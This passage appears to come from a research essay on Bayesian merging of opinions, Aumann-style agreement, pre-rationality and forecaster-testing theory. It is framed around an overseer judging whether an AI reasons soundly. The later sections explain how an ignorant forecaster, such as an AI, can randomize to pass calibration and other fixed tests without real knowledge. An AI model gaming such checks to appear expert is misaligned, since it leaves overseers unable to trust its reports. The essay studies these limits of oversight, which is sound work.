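Neither agent has made a mistake, and both could have predicted this outcome. Before the first test, each thinks there is about a 99% chance that they will learn the truth and the other will end up back at their own prior. By 2,000 tests, they agree that about 80% of future tests will be positive, as absolute continuity requires, but they disagree about what that rate means.

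Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model in which agents are certain how to read the signals, adding some form of doubt, however small, can leave both agents nearly certain of lasting disagreement. They also prove that if the doubts are small enough, the agents' beliefs will be close for as long a stretch as one likes before they separate, as they are between 20 and 100 tests in the table. An overseer who stopped testing during that stretch would wrongly conclude that the evidence had settled the matter.

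The overseer in this example may seem perverse, since they treat 75% positive tests as near-proof of harm and 80% as no evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues defend such reversals with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites seems like strong evidence of a programme, but residue everywhere in the country suggests faulty instruments. This is a good reason to doubt an extraordinary result, but a weaker defence of an overseer who dismisses a test because its positive rate was five points higher than expected. When Acemoglu and colleagues require that more positives never count against harm, lasting disagreement remains possible, but the agents no longer expect it with near certainty.

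How much disagreement lasts depends on how quickly the agents think rates become less likely as they get further from the one expected. If the probability falls very quickly, as under a normal distribution, an overseer who expected 75% still takes 80% as strong evidence of harm, and the agents end up agreeing. If it falls more slowly, as a power of the distance, some disagreement remains even as the overall amount of doubt shrinks to nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues give a formula for two agents who both start at 50%. When the probability falls with the square of the distance, agents who expected 80% and 75% end up less than one percentage point apart, while agents who expected 80% and 60% end up 20 points apart. The theoretical result is therefore worrying mainly when the parties already disagree considerably about what the evidence should look like.

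### Very large sets of hypotheses

A single unknown rate is easy to learn. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if different hypotheses predict different data, a Bayesian's beliefs will concentrate on the true hypothesis as data accumulate, except for a set of hypotheses to which the prior gives zero probability. With a Beta prior on a rate, no value between 0 and 1 is an exception, so the beliefs concentrate on the true rate wherever it lies in that range.

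Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that the exception can matter a great deal when the set of hypotheses has infinitely many dimensions. In their example, a statistician estimates a fixed quantity from noisy measurements, such as how much a drug raises a liver enzyme. The statistician doesn't know the shape of the noise, so they use a standard prior over all possible shapes, the Dirichlet process. According to QuantEcon's summary of the result, beliefs can fail to concentrate on the true value even though the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it.

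Choosing a prior that rules nothing out does not always avoid this problem. In earlier work described by Acemoglu and colleagues, Freedman found that with infinitely many possible signals, an agent can give positive probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the true one and still make predictions that differ dramatically from those of someone who knows the truth. Two distributions can be close by the usual mathematical standard but differ in their tails, and the agent's beliefs may depend heavily on those tails. Knowing that an AI considers every possibility therefore gives an overseer only limited reassurance, because it also matters how the AI distributes probability among those possibilities. In a very large space, nobody can check that distribution by looking at a few hypotheses.

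### Are Bayesians too sure of themselves?

Doob's theorem implies that a Bayesian is certain they will converge to the truth. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers this a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because it requires a kind of arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

Suppose the laboratory issues one result a day for ever, and the question is whether the positives will eventually stop. No finite record can settle this. An open-minded agent should be willing to become confident that they have stopped after a long enough run of negatives, and to lose that confidence after enough new positives. An adversary who knows the agent's prior can exploit this by sending negatives until the agent is at least 50% confident that the positives have stopped, then positives until its confidence falls well below 50%, then negatives again, and so on. The positives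 never stop, but the agent's belief keeps swinging back and forth and never settles on that truth. The agent nevertheless gives zero probability to the set of all sequences on which its beliefs fail to converge. Belot points out that, for an open-minded agent, these sequences are typical in a precise topological sense.

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that we should treat infinite sequences as a way of talking about very large finite samples. An agent can be confident of getting close to the answer a large finite sample would give, without claiming to know the result of an endless experiment. This largely removes the worry for a drug trial, which has a finite number of patients. It helps less with questions that no finite sample can answer, although an overseer rarely needs to settle those.

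Bayesians can also drop countable additivity, which lets them doubt their own convergence as much as they like. But the Blackwell–Dubins theorem then no longer holds for all of their opinions, so they also lose the guarantee of agreeing with others. Brian Weatherson's *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (2015) proposes replacing single probabilities with imprecise ones.

Belot's objection applies to an overseer who uses these theorems. In them, "probability 1" always means probability 1 under someone's own prior. An AI's certainty that it will converge to the truth follows from its being a Bayesian, so it is no evidence that its prior is good.

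### What an overseer can infer

Persistent disagreement about forecasts is informative even if neither party's model is right. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, imagines two sceptics who start with $1 each. One bets against the AI's forecasts and the other against the overseer's, each at odds that the forecaster they bet against considers fair. Suppose the AI keeps giving a 60% chance that the next patient will have raised enzymes, and the overseer keeps giving 40%. The sceptic betting against the AI can make a bet that multiplies their money by 0.83 if the patient has raised enzymes and by 1.25 if not. The other sceptic makes the opposite bet. Whatever the patient's result, the product of their fortunes grows by about 4% a round.

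After 200 rounds the product is about 3,500, so at least one sceptic must have at least $59. The forecaster that sceptic bet against had given at most a 1 in 59 chance of the sceptic ever reaching that amount. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, extends the principle to forecasts of the whole future, so that either at least one forecaster is discredited or their forecasts converge.

The sceptics' winnings show whose forecasts failed but not why. Easley and colleagues study Bayesian investors who bet according to their beliefs. If the true probabilities aren't among the possibilities an investor considers, their losses grow in proportion to time. The same happens to an investor who does consider the true probabilities but makes tiny random errors in weighing old beliefs against new data. An overseer who sees an AI's losses mount this way can reasonably stop relying on its forecasts,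 but can't conclude that it is updating its beliefs incorrectly.

When an AI's forecasts match the overseer's, disagreement about explanations is even weaker evidence that the AI reasons badly. As with the swapped labels, the AI and the overseer may both be updating perfectly, and the overseer would do better to look for a test where the two explanations imply different results.

Fading disagreement is weak evidence that an AI updates correctly, because many bad methods also follow the data eventually. Suppose the AI with the Beta(5,5) prior counts every patient twice. After 3 cases in 10 patients, it reports 0.367 instead of 0.40, which looks like progress to an overseer whose own estimate is 0.20. After 300 cases in 1,000, it reports 0.301 instead of 0.302. The overseer has the best chance of catching the error in the first few rounds, but the AI's forecasts still depend heavily on its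 prior then, so the overseer would need to know that prior to distinguish double counting from correct updating.

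## Agreement theorems and the common prior

Two agents can also come to agree without seeing the same data. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that people who start from the same prior and then learn different things must give an event the same probability once their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The theorem seems to offer an overseer a simple test. The overseer and the AI tell each other their probabilities, revise them and repeat. If they still disagree once their probabilities stop changing, at least one of them must have made a mistake.

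### Aumann's theorem

The theorem has four premises:

- The agents have a common prior, which gives positive probability to every combination of things they might learn.
- Each agent updates soundly on what they learn.
- Each knows what the other would learn in every possible state of the world, though not what the other has in fact learned.
- Their posteriors are common knowledge.

Aumann argues that knowing what the other would learn is not really an extra assumption, because a full description of a state of the world includes who learns what in it. Two people can make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other, but only if they are honest and trust each other.

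Aumann's example has four abstract states, which we can treat as four batches of a drug. Batches 1 and 4 are contaminated. An inspector has picked one batch, and the overseer and the AI want to know whether it is contaminated. Both start out considering each batch equally likely to have been picked. The overseer can tell whether the inspector picked one of the first two batches or one of the last two. The AI can tell only whether the inspector picked batch 4. Each knows what the other can tell. The inspector has in fact picked batch 1.

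The overseer knows that the inspector picked batch 1 or 2 and reports 1/2. The AI learns nothing from this, since the overseer would also have reported 1/2 for batch 3 or 4. The AI knows that the inspector picked batch 1, 2 or 3 and reports 1/3. This rules out batch 4, which the overseer had already ruled out, so the overseer reports 1/2 again. From this second report, the AI learns that the inspector did not pick batch 3. If the inspector had, the AI's report would have left the overseer certain that the batch was clean, and the overseer would have reported 0. The AI now knows that the inspector picked batch 1 or 2, so it raises its probability to 1/2.

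Before either of them spoke, each knew the other's opinion. The overseer could work out that the AI would assign a probability of 1/3 in batch 1 or 2, and the AI knew that the overseer would assign 1/2 whatever the batch. They still disagreed, because the AI didn't know that the overseer knew its opinion. The AI couldn't rule out batch 3, where the overseer would have thought the AI's probability might be 1/3 or 1. The overseer therefore learned nothing new about the batch from the AI's report, but the report made the AI's opinion common knowledge.

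The proof is short. Let *C* be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge, which at the end of this conversation is batches 1 and 2. Since the overseer's opinion $q_1$ is common knowledge, the overseer would hold it wherever in *C* the true state lay. Averaging over *C* gives $q_1$ as the probability of contamination given *C*. The same reasoning about the AI gives $q_2$. With a common prior, that probability can have only one value:

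$$q_1 = P(\text{contaminated} \mid C) = q_2$$

With two priors, it can have two values. Suppose the AI thinks inspectors favour batch 2 and gives it a prior probability of 1/2 and each of the other three batches 1/6. The overseer knows this but still considers all four batches equally likely.

| Report | Equal priors | AI favours batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's first | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AI's first | 1/3 | 1/5 |
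| Overseer's second | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AI's second | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The AI's first report is now 1/6 divided by 5/6, or 1/5. The overseer draws the same conclusion from it as from 1/3, because the AI would have reported 1 for batch 4. From the overseer's second report, the AI again learns that the batch is 1 or 2, and it updates to 1/6 divided by 4/6, or 1/4. Both now have the same information, and their opinions are common knowledge. The overseer could keep reporting 1/2 and the AI 1/4 forever, although neither has made a mistake.

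### What a lasting disagreement shows

Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, suggest that agreement could replace the usual arguments about bets as a standard of rationality. They write that if agents still disagree after a finite number of truthful exchanges, at least one of them may not be rational. But an overseer who hears 1/5 and then 1/4 from the AI can conclude only that one of the theorem's premises has failed. The AI may be lying, or it may have a different prior. It may also have started with equal probabilities but given batch 2 three times its proper weight each time it calculated a posterior, which produces exactly the same reports as the different prior.

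The overseer could tell the first two explanations apart by asking the AI what it believed before it learned anything. An AI with equal priors would report a 1/2 probability of contamination, and one that favoured batch 2 would report 1/3. But an overseer who can rely on that answer can check the AI's updating directly and doesn't need the theorem.

Aumann noticed a similar ambiguity in human disagreements. People who respect each other often disagree about probabilities, perhaps because they have different priors, or because they suspect each other of systematic biases, such as those Tversky and Kahneman had documented two years earlier. Limited computing power is another possible cause. Hanson studied agents who can only estimate what a perfect Bayesian would conclude, and found that their disagreements come from limits on their calculations, not from differences in information.

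The course of the conversation is no more informative, even between agents who share a prior. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if there are finitely many states, agents who take turns announcing their opinions must eventually agree. Polemarchakis later showed that any two finite sequences of opinions strictly between 0% and 100% could come from two agents who update correctly, provided the sequences have the same length and end at the same number. An AI might report 90%, 10% and 70% while the overseer reports 20%, 60% and 70%, and both could be reasoning perfectly. As with Molavi's records of beliefs, some set of signals would explain the swings.

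A reported probability summarises evidence without describing it, so different evidence can lead to the same report. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally probable, and each tosses it privately. One of them then reports a 2/3 chance that the next toss will land heads. That estimate could follow from one head in one toss or three heads in four, and a listener who doesn't know which can't tell how much weight to give it.

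Agreement is also weak evidence of good reasoning. Suppose the overseer sees how one fair coin landed, the AI sees how another landed, and the question is whether the two match. Each reports 50%, so they agree immediately and permanently, although they could work out the answer by combining what they saw. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents who ignored their evidence and always answered 1/2 would also agree immediately. Two AI systems that share errors might do the same.

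### How long agreement takes

Aumann's theorem gives no limit on the length of the conversation. Aaronson suspected that it might be absurdly long, which would explain why honest and rational people disagree, but found the opposite. Two agents with a common prior need only on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages before their opinions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number doesn't depend on how much the agents know. It remains of the same order if they send two-bit summaries instead of exact probabilities.

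We can see why by tracking squared error, much as Augenblick and Rabin tracked movement and uncertainty. When one agent replies to the other's report, it uses both that report and its own evidence. If the agents share a prior, the reply's expected squared error is lower than the report's by exactly the average squared difference between the two. So as long as successive reports differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, each reply reduces the expected squared error by at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. For a yes-or-no question, that error starts at no more than 1/4, so this can happen at most $1/(4\delta\varepsilon^2)$ times. To agree within 10 percentage points with 95% probability, the agents need at most about 500 messages.

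Conversations between such agents would look very odd. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. Bob's new estimate will combine her opinion with his own evidence, and she should expect it to average 90%, not 10% or 15%. An overseer could ask an AI to predict what the overseer's estimate will be after hearing the AI's. If the AI expects the overseer to stay well below its own estimate, it does not believe that they are both honest, sound updaters with a common prior. The AI may be right about that, but its prediction doesn't show which of them is at fault.

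The short conversation requires each agent to know what the other would have learned in every possible state, since otherwise neither can work out what a report implies. The overseer in the batch example knew exactly what the AI could distinguish, but nobody knows this about a large language model. The agents also need to do a great deal of calculation. Aaronson describes a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians, but its running time grows exponentially with $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, and he calls it impractical.

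### Must rational agents share a prior?

Aaronson concludes that the length of the conversation is not the main obstacle to agreement, and that we should look again at where different priors come from. Two people may have had different teachers or friends, but a Bayesian counts such differences in experience as information. If we go back to before all these influences, genes may be the only difference left.

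Aumann attributes to the economist John Harsanyi the view that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. A general version of this view, which philosophers call uniqueness, is that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational opinion on any question. Permissivists deny this, and subjective Bayesians who accept every coherent prior are extreme permissivists. If uniqueness is true, the overseer at 1/2 and the AI at 1/4 can't both be rational, since they have the same information about the batch and about each other.

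One argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes opinions arbitrary. Roger White asked in 2005 why, if the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, anyone should weigh it rather than take a pill that produces one or the other at random. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that people expect their own standards of reasoning, but not a pill, to lead them to the truth. This reply is reasonable, but it commits each person to trusting their own standards over those of an opponent they consider equally rational.

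Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, uses a commitment of this kind to argue for common priors. His premise is that priors have causes and that some causes discredit them. If you learned that experimenters had altered your brain to make you believe that fleas sing, you should give up the belief. So a rational agent should be able to reason about where its prior came from. Standard models don't allow this, because in them every agent is always certain of everyone's prior. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier version of each agent, who doesn't yet know which prior each agent will have. This "pre-agent" has a pre-prior, which is a probability distribution over both ordinary events and the possible assignments of priors.

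His central premise, which he calls pre-rationality, connects the two. An agent's prior should match what their pre-agent would believe on learning who had received which prior:

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

Here $q_i$ is agent *i*'s pre-prior, $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the priors that the *N* agents receive, and *E* is any ordinary event. Because the right-hand side contains only agent *i*'s own prior, a pre-agent who knows its own prior learns nothing more about *E* from the other agents' priors.

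Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that they would have received a prior favouring a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe was more likely. Each must also believe that the other's prior provides no information about whether the universe is finite, except to the extent that it is correlated with their own. Hanson's later blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* describes this attitude as "my prior had special origins".

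The last premise is empirical. Genes may influence how optimistic people are, and siblings inherit those genes through a random process that gives each sibling the same chances and is unrelated to the size of the universe. Someone who accepts this account can't also believe that their own prior tracks the truth and their sister's does not. Hanson concludes that rational agents can have different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from.

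Critics have mostly questioned pre-rationality itself. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an example by Wei Dai, in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will think that other coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. Pre-rationality requires that

$$q(\text{heads} \mid \text{prior } 2/3) = 2/3 \quad\text{and}\quad q(\text{heads} \mid \text{prior } 1/3) = 1/3$$

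But the programmer's toss has no connection with later tosses, so the robot's pre-agent should give heads the same probability in both cases. If the robot believes what the programmer tells it, it can't satisfy the condition, even though it breaks no law of probability. Dai takes pre-rationality to imply that a rational process created the agent, which is often false. Hanson replies that the point is only for an agent to take account of the information in how it was created.

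Pre-rationality rules out some beliefs that seem perfectly reasonable. Suppose a careful programmer builds an AI that believes "if a crank had built me, I would have crazy beliefs, and they would be wrong". This belief violates the condition, which requires the AI's pre-agent to adopt the crank's prior on learning that the AI had received that prior. Hanson accepts this consequence. He aims to show that sane people who know each other to be sane can't agree to disagree.

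Dai makes two further objections in *reflections on prerationality*. One is that if agents should treat their prior as something they learned about themselves, they should treat their values the same way, and then everyone should have the same values. Hanson answers that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the agent changes, whereas values are about the agent. This seems right for ordinary cases, although Hanson notes that different combinations of probabilities and preferences can produce all the same choices.

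Dai also objects that pre-rationality gives no advice to an agent who lacks it. Dai suggests that the robot might reason about the version of itself that would have existed if the programmer's coin had landed the other way. The two versions are in symmetrical positions, so if one moves to 1/2, it can infer that the other would too. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* agrees with Hanson that something seems wrong with the robot's position, and compares the robot to a machine whose memory a cosmic ray has altered. A well-designed machine would repair itself on learning of the damage. But the essay questions why a rule about pre-priors should bind real agents, who don't have them. It also contrasts Hanson's position with that of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that every chain of justification must stop somewhere, so finding some bias in a prior's origin isn't enough reason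 to abandon it.

Hanson's argument could matter for AI systems. If developers can get a different prior by training the same model from a different random starting point, neither version has much reason to think its own prior is more accurate. An overseer who accepts this argument has a reason to question the prior of an AI that keeps it anyway, but no evidence about whether the AI updates correctly. Dai's robot, for example, can keep its 2/3 and still apply Bayes' rule correctly to everything it sees.

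### Looking for a common prior

Other researchers have asked what happens when agents have different priors but can still talk. The game theorist Ziv Hellman measured how far agents are from sharing a prior by the smallest total change in their probabilities that would give them one. For two agents who each have a single prior, this distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if their priors are the same and can't exceed 2. In the batch example, the AI's probability for batch 2 is 1/4 higher than the overseer's, and its probability for each of the other three is 1/12 lower, so the distance is 1/2.

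Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, uses this measure in a framework for humans and AI systems. There are *N* agents and *M* tasks, each with up to *D* possible states. On each task, the agents want their estimates of some quantity to be within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with a total failure probability of at most $\delta$. They don't need to start with a common prior. Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is

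$$O\!\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

where the *O* means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. For one person and one AI working on one task, this is of the order of $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. The *D* is the cost of finding a common prior, and it can be very large. A question that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states.

Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which apply even to agents with unlimited computing power. In the worst case, they need at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, whatever method they use. If they look for a common prior first, and no message changes their probabilities too abruptly, the bound rises to the order of

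$$MN^2\left[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\right]$$

where $\nu$ is a minimum distance between their priors. For agents with limited computing power, the time that Nayebi's method takes can grow exponentially with *D*. Nayebi concludes that people should choose a small number of objectives on which they want AI systems to agree with them.

An earlier version, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, describes how the agents find the common prior. They take turns reporting their estimates, and each report may rule out some states. After every round, a procedure looks for a single prior that would produce all the agents' current posteriors. Once it finds one, all the agents condition on that prior and continue as in Aaronson's protocol. Nayebi relies on a result by Hellman and Dov Samet, who showed that once the agents' information is fine-grained enough, some common prior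 will fit any posteriors.

Suppose the AI gets better information, so that it can now recognise batches 1 and 4 and is unsure only between 2 and 3. The overseer can still tell the first two batches from the last two. The overseer considers batches 1 and 2 equally likely, and likewise 3 and 4. The AI considers batch 2 three times as likely as batch 3. The only prior that fits these relative probabilities gives batches 1 and 2 a probability of 3/8 each, and batches 3 and 4 a probability of 1/8 each. The first two batches then total 75%, which is higher than both the overseer's original 50% and the AI's original 67%.

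Adopting this prior wouldn't change what either agent believes after looking at the batch, because the prior was chosen to reproduce those beliefs. It also wouldn't show that the beliefs were sound. If the AI had mistakenly considered batch 2 ten times as likely as batch 3, the procedure would have produced a different prior to fit. Hellman and Samet's condition guarantees that some prior fits, whether or not the agents have updated correctly. With two agents, the condition also holds only when their combined information identifies the true state, so their priors would no longer matter if they told each other everything. For example, if the overseer knows that it is batch 1 or 2 and the AI knows that it is batch 2 or 3, together they can tell that it is batch 2.

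The original example is harder. After the conversation, both agents know only that it is batch 1 or 2. The overseer considers these equally likely, while the AI considers batch 2 three times as likely, and no single prior fits both. Nayebi's procedure then calls for more messages. The proof assumes that while agents disagree, some further report will surprise one of them and narrow down the possibilities. This holds for agents who share a prior, but the overseer and the AI can each predict everything the other will report, so no message rules anything out and the procedure never ends. The upper bound therefore fails for them if they want to agree within 10 percentage points. The general lower bound is unaffected, because in the 2025 version Nayebi proves it for agents who share a prior from the start.

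The overseer and the AI could agree without new evidence only if one of them adopted a new prior. If the AI adopted the overseer's prior, its answer would move from 1/4 to 1/2 although it had learned nothing. The two would then agree, but the overseer would have no reason to think the AI's earlier answer was unsound, and in fact it was sound.

This may be acceptable for Nayebi's purpose. Nayebi treats alignment as getting an AI to agree with a person about something the person already prefers. An AI may lose little by giving up its own view of someone's preferences, but it would lose a lot by giving up what it knows about a drug. Nayebi also suggests that models trained largely on human text may start close to people's priors on average. That would make disagreements smaller, but the priors could still be far apart on the unusual questions where an overseer most needs help.

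### Calibration in place of a prior

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) require a track record instead of a common prior. They imagine a doctor and a predictive model that discuss one case a day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter in a database, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The doctor and the model take turns stating a probability until their probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and then the answer is revealed.

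Both must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. Take all the days on which the doctor said 30% and the model replied 50%. On those days the event must happen half the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of successive reports at every stage of the conversation. Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties satisfy this condition over enough days, then on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days they agree within

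$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds. This has the same form as Aaronson's bound, and squared error explains it again. When the model replaces the doctor's 30% with a calibrated 50%, the average squared error on those days falls by 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements can't continue for long on many days. The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones, and longer conversations bring larger gains.

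This helps an overseer interpret disagreement better than Aumann's theorem does. If an overseer and an AI keep disagreeing on many days, at least one of them is miscalibrated, and the overseer can tell which from the outcomes. This condition is much easier to meet than perfect Bayesian reasoning. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately satisfies the condition, whoever the model is talking to.

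But an AI can update soundly and still fail conversation calibration. A Bayesian is guaranteed to satisfy the condition only if its prior is correct. Suppose one new drug in ten harms the liver, and the AI starts at 50% as before. It reports 80% after every positive test, but only about 31% of those drugs prove harmful, so it fails even though every update was sound. Another AI could pass by repeating the physician's figure of 31%, which is correct on average. The conversion method is similarly limited as a test of reasoning, because it corrects a model's reports using past outcomes and works however the model arrived at them.

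Collina and colleagues also consider a doctor who names a treatment instead of a probability. The two parties then reach approximate agreement about what to do within $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, if they meet a version of the condition suited to decisions. However, the action they agree on may not be the best one given their combined knowledge. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) construct a case with two agents and three pieces of evidence. The second piece alone is never strong enough to overturn the first agent's recommendation, so both agents keep repeating that recommendation. In a quarter of cases, the second and third pieces together would have overturned it. If the agents exchange exact probabilities instead, they recover all the evidence.

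Shi and colleagues then tested language models that each saw a different view of the same maze and had to agree on a route. Asking the models to state probabilities often worked no better than having them propose moves. The researchers consider overconfidence and a tendency to drift towards whatever the previous speaker said as likely distortions. Using past cases to correct the stated probabilities improved decisions for every model tested.

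## Testing a forecaster who may misreport

Collina and colleagues' protocol replaces a common prior with a calibrated track record. An overseer who relies on such a record has to consider whether an AI could produce one without knowing anything. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem since the 1990s, usually by imagining an ignorant forecaster who wants to pass for an expert.

Suppose an AI states the probability that each patient who takes a drug will develop raised liver enzymes. In this literature, a test is a rule, announced in advance, that compares forecasts with outcomes and passes or fails the forecaster. Its false-rejection rate is the highest probability that it fails an expert who knows and reports the true probabilities. A forecaster can manipulate the test if some strategy, usually a randomized one, is likely to pass whatever happens to the patients. Such a strategy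 requires no knowledge of the drug, so passing doesn't show that the forecaster has any.

### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can manipulate the calibration test. For each probability $p$ that the forecaster uses, the tester compares $p$ with how often the event happened on those occasions:

$$\text{calibration score} = \sum_p (\text{share of forecasts equal to } p) \times (\text{observed frequency} - p)^2$$

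A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. A forecaster who never randomizes can't guarantee a low score, because an adversary who predicts each forecast could make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points, and the score would be at least 0.25.

The forecaster can defeat this adversary by randomizing, even if the adversary knows the forecaster's method and has seen every earlier forecast. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the field, gives a short proof. Suppose forecasts must be whole percentages, and the adversary must reveal how it will choose the outcomes, including any odds it will use. The forecaster can then calculate the correct probability for each patient and round it. Over a long enough record, the expected score will be at most 0.01. A theorem from game theory,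 explained below, implies that some random strategy does equally well when the adversary reveals nothing.

Calibration is a weak standard. If healthy and affected patients alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance that the patient is affected is calibrated, and so is one who alternates between 0% and 100% and is right every time. A tester could also check calibration separately for odd-numbered patients, for patients who follow two healthy ones, and so on. But Foster and Vohra report that an ignorant forecaster can eventually satisfy every check on an infinite list, even the list of all such checks that a computer program could carry out.

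### The minimax argument

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to every test that reaches a verdict by a fixed deadline. If such a test rejects a correct forecaster with probability at most $\varepsilon$, an ignorant forecaster has a strategy for passing it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every possible sequence of outcomes.

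For example, three patients can produce eight records of who is healthy and who is not. Suppose the tester asks for the probability of each record and fails the forecaster if the one they called least likely occurs. The least likely of eight records has a probability of at most 1/8, so a true expert passes at least seven times in eight. Someone who knows nothing can call a random record the least likely and also pass seven times in eight, whatever happens to the patients.

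The general proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent called Nature.

1. Nature chooses the probabilities that generate the outcomes, and the forecaster chooses what to report. The forecaster wants the highest possible chance of passing, and Nature wants the lowest.
2. Suppose Nature has to choose first and reveal its choice. The forecaster can report exactly those probabilities, and then passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, because the test rarely fails anyone who reports the truth. Nature gains nothing by drawing at random from several sets of probabilities, because their average is itself a set of probabilities that the forecaster can report.
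3. The minimax theorem says that, under certain conditions, a player in such a game who can randomize does as well by choosing first as by choosing after the opponent has revealed their strategy.
4. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ whatever Nature chooses. Since Nature could make any one sequence certain, the strategy must work on every sequence.

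The deadline matters because it makes the chance of passing vary smoothly with Nature's choice, which is one of the theorem's conditions. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known tests, and this mixture is itself a test that experts usually pass. Their argument assumes the forecaster knows roughly how likely the tester is to use each test.

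### Opinions that merge

If forecasters are honest, a tester can test any opinion by choosing an event that is very unlikely under that opinion and rejecting the opinion if the event happens. Pomatto and colleagues show that when forecasters may misreport, what a test can achieve depends on whether opinions merge. They drop the deadline, so the forecaster announces probabilities for all possible endless sequences of patients, and the tester may fail the forecaster after any finite number of patients. A forecaster who never fails passes. The tester can catch manipulators if, for every strategy a forecaster might use, there is some finite record after which the forecaster is certain to have failed.

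The forecaster may be free to announce any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms of rational choice. In that case, if honest forecasters expect to pass a test with probability $1-\varepsilon$, an ignorant one can manipulate it with probability as close to $1-\varepsilon$ as they like. But if the forecaster may announce only opinions that merge with every compatible opinion, there is a test that no strategy can manipulate, and its false-rejection rate can be as low as the tester likes. ("Compatible" here means absolutely continuous, as in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.)

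The difference comes from countable additivity, which Savage's axioms don't require. The axioms do forbid giving positive probability to one exact endless sequence, such as every patient staying healthy forever. With countable additivity, the probability of an unbroken run of healthy patients must therefore shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. Without it, an AI can be certain that exactly one patient will ever react to the drug while considering no patient more likely than any other. It gives each patient zero probability of being the one, so it is certain that the first million patients will stay healthy, and the same holds for any finite number.

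This AI's opinion doesn't merge with that of an agent who is certain that the unlucky patient has an even number. The AI gives this a 50% probability, and the two never come to agree because both expect to see only healthy patients for as long as anyone watches. Pomatto and colleagues prove that merging fails only when, as here, an opinion is an average of two different opinions that give every finite record the same probability.

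When opinions do merge, the tester can build a working test by picking one sequence in advance, such as the one in which every patient stays healthy. The tester fails a forecaster if all the patients so far have been healthy and the forecaster gave such a run a probability below 5%. An AI that gives each patient a 10% chance of raised enzymes fails if the first 29 are healthy, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is about 4.7%. An AI that gives 50% fails after five. By its own opinion, an honest forecaster has less than a 5% chance of failing. An ignorant one who chooses at random from any finite number of such opinions is certain to fail if the healthy run is long enough. The AI that expects exactly one reaction would never fail, however long the run lasted, so the test can't work if the rules allow opinions like that one.

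The impossibility proof uses the same kind of opinion. The minimax theorem's conditions hold only if Nature can also choose probabilities that the axioms forbid, such as certainty that everyone stays healthy. The forecaster can't report that certainty, but can report the opinion that expects exactly one reaction. This opinion gives at least as much probability as the certainty does to anything a finite record could confirm. A similar substitute exists for every forbidden choice. Since the tester can fail a forecaster only from a finite record, the substitute passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and the minimax argument works.

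The test based on healthy patients has almost no practical use, because every forecaster passes if the first patient develops raised enzymes. Pomatto and colleagues also show that no test avoids this weakness completely. For any definition of a "small" set of sequences that meets a few mild conditions, some strategy is certain to pass on a set that isn't small.

### Ignorance and concealment

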